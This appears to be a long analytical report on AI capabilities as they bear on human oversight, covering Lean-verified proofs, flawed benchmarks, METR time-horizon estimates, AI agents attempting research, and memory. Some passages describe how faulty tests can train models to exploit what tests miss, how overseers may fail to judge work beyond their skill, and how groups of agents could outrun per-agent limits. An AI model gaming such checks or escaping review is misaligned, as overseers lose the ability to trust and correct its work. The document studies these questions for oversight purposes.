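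Expert assessment is far slower. If an expert needs a day to grade a piece of research, grading a thousand attempts takes about four working years, and training can require many more attempts. A developer can use another model as the grader, but then the model being trained learns to produce whatever the grader rates highly, including work it rates highly by mistake.

The timing of recent progress fits this explanation. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported that developers of all the major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The striking gains came where answers are easy to verify, mostly without larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, which mainly cover programming and mathematics.

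Epoch AI didn't find the same speed-up on WeirdML V2, where models write machine-learning code for unusual problems without external tools, and a program also scores the results. It suggests that developers haven't focused their training on this kind of set-up, though it has too little early data to be sure. If that's right, an automatic check makes fast progress possible, but developers still have to train for that kind of task.

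### FrontierMath

In late 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original, unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. According to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, written about a month later, the best model at the time solved around 2 percent of them. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI then announced a score of 25 percent for o3, a model it hadn't yet released. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models scored about 10 percent at the start of 2025 and about 25 percent by that October.

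In July 2025, Epoch AI added a harder tier of 50 problems, Tier 4, and the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and had then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after launching it.

These two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after it found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of errors and each one caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored about 58 percent on the old version. Faulty problems therefore can't account for most of the rise from 5 percent.

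A high score on FrontierMath shows that a model found the right answers, but it could have reached some of them by an incomplete argument or a good guess. Mathematicians usually want a proof, which is harder to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on ten research-level problems that each required a complete argument. OpenAI acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The people who wrote the problems already had solutions, but at least a couple had been open for years before that.

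### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean can remove much of this difficulty. A person or model writes a precise statement and then a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier results and a short list of axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, then unless the kernel has a fault, the statement follows from those axioms, regardless of how long the proof is or who wrote it.

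The kernel can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. In ordinary mathematics, for example, dividing by zero has no meaning, but Lean's main library sets 1/0 to 0 for convenience. Lean will therefore accept a proof that some number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0, since *x* = 0 does, although a mathematician would call the claim false. That mistake is easy to spot, but similar ones can be harder to notice in the definitions that a long statement relies on, so someone who understands the subject still needs to read both.

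OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from summer 2026, shows how much reading this can save. An internal version of Astra had resolved or made substantial progress on ten problems. According to Willison, none had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI released Lean versions of the results, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, from an Italian website, notes that one file in the release lists the twelve main results with the axioms each one uses. A mathematician who wants to check the translation into Lean can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. But the review status listed in the file is "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun when noze wrote about the release.

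Mathematicians checked an earlier result themselves. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that for large *n* the number grows only barely faster than *n*. According to noze, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 by finding arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

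It would be hard to give every new result this much attention. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Next Web reports that many of them have Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Experts have to read those in full. If a third of the manuscripts lacked a Lean proof, checking them would take one mathematician about five years at a rate of one a week. Journals often need months or years to review a single paper, so it will probably be a while before anyone knows how many of these results are correct.

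Companies other than OpenAI also claim new results. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude considerably improved on results that had stood for decades about the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

A correct Lean proof also doesn't show how important a result is or how much it adds to what mathematicians already knew. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, an opinion piece for MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that experts who examined the summer's mathematical results found them less novel than they first appeared.

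Published proofs also don't show how often a model fails. OpenAI says it spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems, but Willison points out that it didn't say how many other problems it spent that much on without success. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* does report failures. Its best agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

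A success rate of under 3 percent would be a serious problem if the agent wrote ordinary proofs, because experts might have to read hundreds of plausible arguments to find the nine that worked. With Lean, the checker rejects the failures, so nobody has to read them. A quick check therefore helps with oversight even when a model is usually wrong, as long as the overseer can trust the check.

### When the tests are wrong

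SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. For a long time, developers treated the score as a standard measure of coding ability.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems (27.6 percent of the set) that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4 percent of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a particular function name that the problem description never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

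The auditors chose problems that models often failed, so the share of faulty tests is probably lower among the rest. But the faulty tests they found, in 59.4 percent of 138 problems, affect about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set of 500. If those tests accepted only the intended solutions, a perfect programmer who hadn't seen them would score at most 84 percent, though a model that remembered them could score higher.

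An OpenAI audit also found problems in about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder test of the same kind.

These faults make models look worse than they are, but a test can also pass bad code if it doesn't cover the case that goes wrong. An overseer is more likely to miss this second kind of fault, because somebody may investigate when a test rejects good work, but nobody has a reason to investigate a false pass. If a developer uses a test with this fault for reinforcement learning, the training will also reward the model for finding what the test misses.

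Lean and software tests are both quick checks, but passing a software test is much weaker evidence that the work is correct in general. Lean checks every step of a proof, so the overseer mainly has to check the statement being proved. A software test checks only how the program behaves on the examples someone thought to include.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

Most tests of AI agents depend on automatic scoring, which limits what they can measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that researchers tend to choose clear-cut tasks because a machine can score them, and so leave out much of the messiness of real work. The newsletter Understanding AI makes a similar point and notes that people at work sometimes have to figure out what needs doing first.

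METR has acknowledged that automatic scoring tends to make its tasks less open-ended and reduces "the need for sensible value judgments" (quoted in Witkin, *Against the METR graph*). It also said that few tasks in its older test suite required careful use of a limited resource.

METR has since added tasks that depend more on judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, alongside an update to METR's time horizons. Newsroom America (2026) describes two of the new tasks in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

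In one case, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs but didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Both tasks resemble parts of an overseer's job. An overseer has to decide which behaviour an evaluation should test and what result would be worrying, and has to tell a strong argument from a merely fluent one. Poor results on either task are a reason to be cautious about handing this work to models, although philosophical arguments are quite different from most of what an overseer reads.

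METR also found signs of progress, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, but perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard of quality without being one METR would use. Newsroom America's summary gives no scores for either task, so it doesn't show how far models were from human performance.

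The results also depend on who did the rating. METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, so they are good judges of whether a design would work. But they may have been looking for evaluations that met METR's own needs, and another organisation might have found a use for some of the designs they rejected.

### Two attempts at AI research

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by METR's results. He had recently helped lead a more detailed test of research judgment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the central questions from two research papers that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote those papers, and had spent months thinking about the same questions, then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it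 for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resembles the data it was prepared for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The agents had five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six.

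The graders rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem, including rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also similar to the original authors'.

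Both agents went wrong when interpreting their results. They started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up on them too early. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

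Time and money don't seem to have been the main constraint, because neither agent spent even half of its model-usage budget. The agents asked another copy of the model to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. They could have used the remaining budget to test a better idea, but they mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats.

These AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the human graders. For example, the AI reviewer and the human grader both noticed that the personas agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. But the AI reviews listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

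Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts by the agents to hide or misrepresent results. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. But the agents' papers were hard to oversee because the writing was so dense and heavily qualified that one grader found it obscured what the agents had done.

These results call for caution because there were only two papers, the graders knew that AI had written them, and some graders were co-authors of the study. The graders may also have preferred the methods they had used themselves. The original researchers had worked for months, so the study doesn't show how a person would have done in six days. NeurIPS rejects most of the papers people submit, so a rejection alone doesn't put the agents below a typical researcher. The low scores and detailed criticisms are more informative than the verdicts.

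A weak harness probably doesn't explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding software and saw nearly all the same problems.

AI-written papers have done better with reviewers who didn't know their origin. Kirgis and colleagues mention AI Scientist-v2, a system that submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. They argue that such successes are weak evidence because developers can submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. Blind reviewers also have less time and may know less about the question. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

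### A lasting lead or a lag

People may keep their lead in judgment for a long time. Researchers learn which questions are worth asking partly by spending months on bad ones, and that experience is hard to turn into a score that a program can calculate in seconds. If this is the main obstacle, models should keep improving at mathematics and well-tested code while expert ratings of their research change little. Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' study with newer models should then produce better engineering but equally poor decisions.

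Alternatively, judgment may be improving too, but later. In that case, newer models should make better use of criticism, return to promising ideas they dropped too early and get higher marks from experts. More kinds of work should also become checkable, as proofs did when researchers started using Lean. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run their test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The results should help distinguish the two possibilities.

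Some existing evidence supports a lag. METR's ratings of evaluation design rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents on real research tasks there rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

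OpenAI's tasks involve more than judgment, though, and a researcher has usually decided what needs doing before giving one to an agent. Success also varied with the type of work, with agents succeeding at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The low figure for coding shows that a task's subject doesn't determine how well models do. Tests may miss much of what makes that kind of code good, such as whether it runs efficiently on thousands of machines, but OpenAI's breakdown doesn't establish the cause.

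Models have improved at mathematics fast enough to cast doubt on predictions that humans will keep a lead. Tao expected the hardest FrontierMath problems to remain unsolved by models for several years, but less than two years later models scored nearly perfectly on an even harder tier. However, developers could train models on mathematics with automatic scoring. Models are much less likely to improve as quickly at judgment unless developers find a substitute for that scoring.

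AI reviewers might provide a quick check on research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model that reliably recognises good research could supply the scores for reinforcement learning. The AI reviewers in their study consistently rejected bad papers, but every paper they reviewed was bad, so they may simply reject everything. METR's finding that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments is also discouraging. A proper test would measure whether AI reviewers can pick out the good papers from a mixed set, and whether they still can after a model has been trained to get high scores from them.

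Faster AI development could shorten a lag. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI), describes an investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. But as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains, METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, so the estimate is weak evidence about judgment. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

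A lag seems somewhat more likely than a permanent lead, mainly because METR's ratings improved within a year. Those ratings are one organisation's assessment of one kind of task and give little basis for predicting when models might catch up. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Overseers may also struggle to tell when a model has caught up. METR's researchers could recognise that the AI-designed evaluations weren't useful because they knew more about evaluation than the models did. If a model becomes better than they are at designing evaluations, they may reject a good design because they don't see its point, or accept a flawed one because they can't find the flaw. Lean can confirm a mathematical proof that no person could find, but no comparable check exists for the choice of a research question.

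## Length of task and planning

A research project can fail even when the question is good, because it takes weeks of work in which each step depends on earlier ones. Whoever does the work has to plan it, keep track of what they have done, and catch mistakes before building on them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out individual steps. Models have since learned to finish far longer tasks, at least when a program can score the result, but the tasks they finish unaided inside AI companies are much shorter.

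### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon to describe what AI can do in human terms. METR takes the human time for each task and a record of which tasks an agent completes, then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Because of the logarithm, an increase from 10 to 20 minutes counts the same as one from 5 to 10 hours.

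One way to write the curve is

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In 2025, for example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave that model's horizon as 289 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent. The curve passes through both points if (27/289)^*b* equals one quarter, so *b* is about 0.58. Each doubling of the task's length then cuts the odds of success by a third.

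The last column below shows what would happen if the agent instead made fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of human work and had the same 50 percent horizon.

| Time a person needs | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant rate of fatal mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

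METR's curve is much flatter, so length explains only part of what makes a task hard. Some short tasks probably contain a step the model can't do at all, while some long ones are repetitive or give the agent a chance to find and fix its own mistakes. An overseer therefore can't assume a short task is safe to hand over. On METR's curve, Opus 4.5 still fails one in five tasks that take a person 27 minutes.

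The bottom row is also the least certain. METR's suite then had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The upper end of the range for Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a lack of data.

### How long the horizon is now

METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, soon reached the limits of the new suite as well. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

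In the update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, presumably at 50 percent success. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

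| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

These values come from different versions of the suite but fit the reported trend. They rose from 3 hours to 40 in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, doubling every three and a half months.

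This is faster than some well-informed people expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and gave a 20 percent chance that it would be above roughly 40 hours. By March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She also warned against taking the latest horizon estimates literally, partly because METR has few very long tasks.

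Two re-analyses show which of METR's findings depend on such choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28 to 47 percent after accounting for people's failed attempts, because METR averages only the successful ones. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

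An error of that size would turn a 40-hour horizon into anything from 17 to 92 hours. It would shift the date on which models reach a given length by only a little over four months, because the horizon currently grows by a factor of 2.3 in that time. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. This possible bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler, who had AI write nearly all the code for the analysis, has asked METR for the data to check it.

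*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but outside that range METR's assumption was close to correct. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons up to 2025 may have come from models crossing this range. Frontier models' horizons at 50 percent success are now well beyond it, so this effect can't explain the growth during 2026.

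### What agents finish at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has begun to publish how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. In September, it described using an AI classifier to sort these tasks by outcome and by how long they would have taken a person. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

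In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the data because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction. A task may well succeed if a researcher corrects the agent halfway through, but someone has to follow the work closely enough to see that it is going wrong.

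The November data cover only what agents do on their own, and the type of work mattered at least as much as its length. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), agents succeeded at 69 percent of communication tasks, 58 percent of analysis tasks and 43 percent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives success rates of 72 percent for technical questions but only 29 percent for requests to build environments for training and testing models.

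People also still do most of the planning. OpenAI sorted what its agents write by research activity, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This doesn't show that agents can't do high-level planning, because researchers may prefer to keep that work for themselves. Specialists at OpenAI credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although one said an agent had suggested important ideas. This division of labour helps oversight, because a person who planned the work knows what the result should look like.

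Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so it shows no trend. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. On his reading, agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's chart are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

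### Why the figures are so far apart

Part of the difference comes from whose working time is used to measure a task. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be as much as ten times faster. A five-hour task by METR's measure might therefore take the researcher who wrote the code half an hour. Even if OpenAI and Google used expert times throughout, and the full factor of ten applied, models would still do three to four times worse on real work than the projections suggest.

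In practice, researchers also sometimes make ambiguous or impossible requests, and the tools an agent depends on sometimes break. Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for both problems, so they shouldn't explain much of what remains. He counts them as part of real work, which is reasonable for measuring how much a company gets from its agents, but they are less relevant to what a model could do with a clear request.

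Both METR's and OpenAI's results depend on the choice of tasks. METR mostly selects work that a program can score, which favours models. At OpenAI, researchers choose what to hand over, and the company warns that their choices may have changed as models improved. In September it reported that they increasingly delegate higher-level work. If a four-hour task was typically harder in October than in March, the agents improved more than their success rates suggest. OpenAI does not estimate the size of this effect.

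Naam's numbers also depend on his choice of an 80 percent success rate, as a rough calculation from OpenAI's published figures shows. The calculation assumes that tasks of two to four hours typically take 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours typically take 5.7, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. Fitting a METR-style curve to the success rates for March (23 and 13 percent) and October (46 and 35 percent) gives the following horizons.

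| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80 percent happens to match Naam's, although he used more detailed data and made adjustments. In the same records, progress on real work was only somewhat slower than on METR's suite at 50 percent success, but it nearly stopped at 80 percent. Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern in 2025, when it set a record at 50 percent but was no better than older models at 80 percent.

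The 80 percent row is much weaker than the other, because it extends a curve based on tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. Both of Naam's figures also fall in the range where Fithian found that task length makes little difference to success rates. If that is true of company work too, a small change in success rates could move the 80 percent horizon from 10 minutes to 30 or back.

Naam argues that the gap between the charts and real work is widening. Real work may instead follow the same curve with a delay. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold difference would mean a delay of about a year and a half. The table is consistent with a gap that widens slowly at 50 percent success and rapidly at 80 percent, but two dates aren't enough to establish either trend. OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, and Newsroom America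 notes that people disagree about what this means.

The right figure for an overseer depends on the work. METR's horizon is a fair guide for a clearly specified task with a good test suite, after some allowance for how well the people involved know the project. The company records are a better guide for everything else, and they suggest that an agent left alone with half a day of ordinary research work will fail more often than not. Whether the overseer needs the 50 or the 80 percent figure depends on how serious a failure would be.

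### How fast the gap is moving

All these figures will soon be out of date, and AI may be shortening the time they stay current. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as before, based on an investigation inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. METR had access to data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and staff for interviews (Infobae, 2026).

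The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Rodriguez, the data include three internal models that are better than anything the public has seen. Including them affects the estimate. An earlier estimate in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, which left out the newest unreleased models, was 1.7.

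METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It gave little weight to some of the more dramatic evidence, such as Anthropic staff's estimates in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. People answered those polls with little thought, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

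METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times reflects its doubts about whether the index measures real improvement. The index covers work that is easy to verify, which may exaggerate the gain, and Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly before October 2025. Further automation could also make progress faster than METR estimates. METR saw no obstacle that would prevent more progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and isn't confident in that finding.

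Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's account, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. Anthropic had invited the review and was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

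OpenAI's figures indicate a much smaller acceleration. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam suggests that Anthropic's faster pace came partly from catching up with its competitors, which would explain the difference between its figures and OpenAI's.

He also gives a rule of thumb that the 80 percent time horizon doubles with every five points on the index, which would be about every 4.3 months at 14 points a year. If a developer moving at that pace sped up by two times, METR's central estimate, its horizon would double about every two months. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would give doubling times from 3.3 months down to six weeks. The rule comes from METR's scored tasks, so it may not hold for ordinary work.

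The answer matters in practice at Anthropic, which has set a threshold at two years of progress in one year. By the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In August, it said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold, but Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has.

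### What a limited horizon gives an overseer

When an agent can reliably do only short pieces of work, someone has to divide a long project and review each piece before starting the next. Suppose an overseer divides a 40-hour project into pieces that an agent completes 80 percent of the time. Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 27 minutes, would need about 89 pieces. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, would need 10, based on the four-hour horizon in METR's chart. On Naam's reading of OpenAI's data, the project would still need 150.

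An agent that would fail at a long task has to work in shorter stretches, and each break gives the overseer a chance to notice that the work has gone in the wrong direction before much else depends on it. As agents become able to complete longer tasks, a company that wants to check the work has to interrupt an agent that could have continued, which slows the work somewhat.

Frequent breaks also take a lot of attention. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. If each of 16 agents stopped every half hour, the researcher would have something to look at about every two minutes. Agents also finish each piece of work much sooner than a person would, so the breaks come closer together than you would expect from how long people take. A short horizon therefore helps most when someone supervises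 only a few agents, which many researchers no longer do.

Short horizons also help when failures are easy to see. If an agent gets stuck or produces code that doesn't run, the overseer can tell roughly where its abilities end. But TechRadar, citing OpenAI's data, reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. Such mistakes are harder to find in a week's work than in half an hour's, because there is more to read and later parts may depend on them.

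A good automatic check reveals failures in tasks of any length, and also lets an agent take on work beyond its time horizon. On the curve for Opus 4.5, one attempt at an eight-hour task succeeds 43 percent of the time. If three attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 81 percent of the time, and a test suite could identify it. The gain is smaller in practice because an agent that fails once often fails again for the same reason. Without a check, the overseer has no easy way to choose among the three results.

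Sumner estimated that translating Bun would take three engineers a year, far beyond any measured horizon, but the copies of Claude worked file by file and checked their work against a test suite. A horizon of a week describes what one agent can do in one attempt without help, so AI projects can still amount to more than a week of human work.

A group of agents can complete longer tasks than any one of them could alone, even if nobody planned for that. During the Hugging Face incident, agents exchanged messages and files for five days, which could have let one agent continue from what another had found. An overseer who relied on each agent's limited horizon to keep projects small would have misjudged what the agents could do together.

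## Memory and learning between sessions

An agent that continues another's work needs a record of what the other found. A single agent on a week-long project also needs one, because on Friday it has to use what it learned on Monday. People remember much of their earlier work without trying. A model can hold information in its weights, in its context window, or in external notes and files.

### Weights, context and notes

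A model's weights are the numbers in its network that training adjusts. They store the knowledge the model had on release, much like the education a new employee brings to a job. The employee's brain keeps changing at work, but developers normally don't change a model's weights after training.

The context window is the text a model can work with at one time, including its instructions, the conversation and any files it has opened. The largest windows hold about a million tokens, or 750,000 words, which would take an overseer 52 hours to read. No person can keep that much in mind, but a person can remember the gist of a conversation a week later. A model loses the contents of its context window when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep old memories but can't form new ones.

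Notes and files outside the model can outlast a session. The harness saves them and later puts the relevant ones back into the context window. For example, ChatGPT recalls a user's name from stored text. Its weights don't change, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out.

If an overseer mentions in March that a customer wants invoices in euros, an employee will probably get April's invoice right and may start asking other customers which currency they prefer. A model will get April's invoice right only if a note of the preference was saved and the harness retrieves it. The note won't by itself make the model more careful with other customers.

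### Recall within one context window

MRCR v2, a common test of long-context recall, hides eight near-identical requests in a very long conversation, for example eight requests for a poem on the same subject. The model must then reproduce its answer to one of them, such as the sixth.

In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models near the million-token limit. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5 percent. An earlier model, GPT-5.2, had scored 98.2 percent, but on conversations of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Its context window was limited to 256,000 tokens.

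OpenAI's newer models do much better. On conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI reports scores of 73.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On conversations half as long, Sol scored 91.5 percent and Astra 100 percent. These figures are self-reported, as were all eight results on the leaderboard in LLM Stats' *MRCR v2 (8-needle)*.

None of these sources gives a human score. A person working from memory would do terribly, but a person with a search box could probably find all eight requests in a few minutes. The test therefore shows only a small gap over an overseer with ordinary tools. A model may have a larger advantage in noticing that page 10 contradicts page 900, which a search box can't do and this test doesn't measure.

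### Agents that use records of earlier work

Long-context tests give the model all the text at once. As *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) notes, they don't measure whether a system writes down the right things and finds them later.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored records can give an agent the knowledge of an experienced colleague. The researchers collected records of agents working on customised websites, including an online shop and a system for office tasks. A memory system took in up to 500 of these records, about 115 million tokens, and then had to find the evidence for each of 451 questions. A separate model answered using only that evidence. Without any records, the best frontier model they tried answered 14.1 percent of the questions correctly, so general knowledge was little help.

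A common method, which retrieves stored passages that resemble the question, reached at most 48.5 percent. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached 69.3 percent by searching the records as ordinary files, although it took about three minutes per question. With extra instructions and search tools, it reached 72.5 percent.

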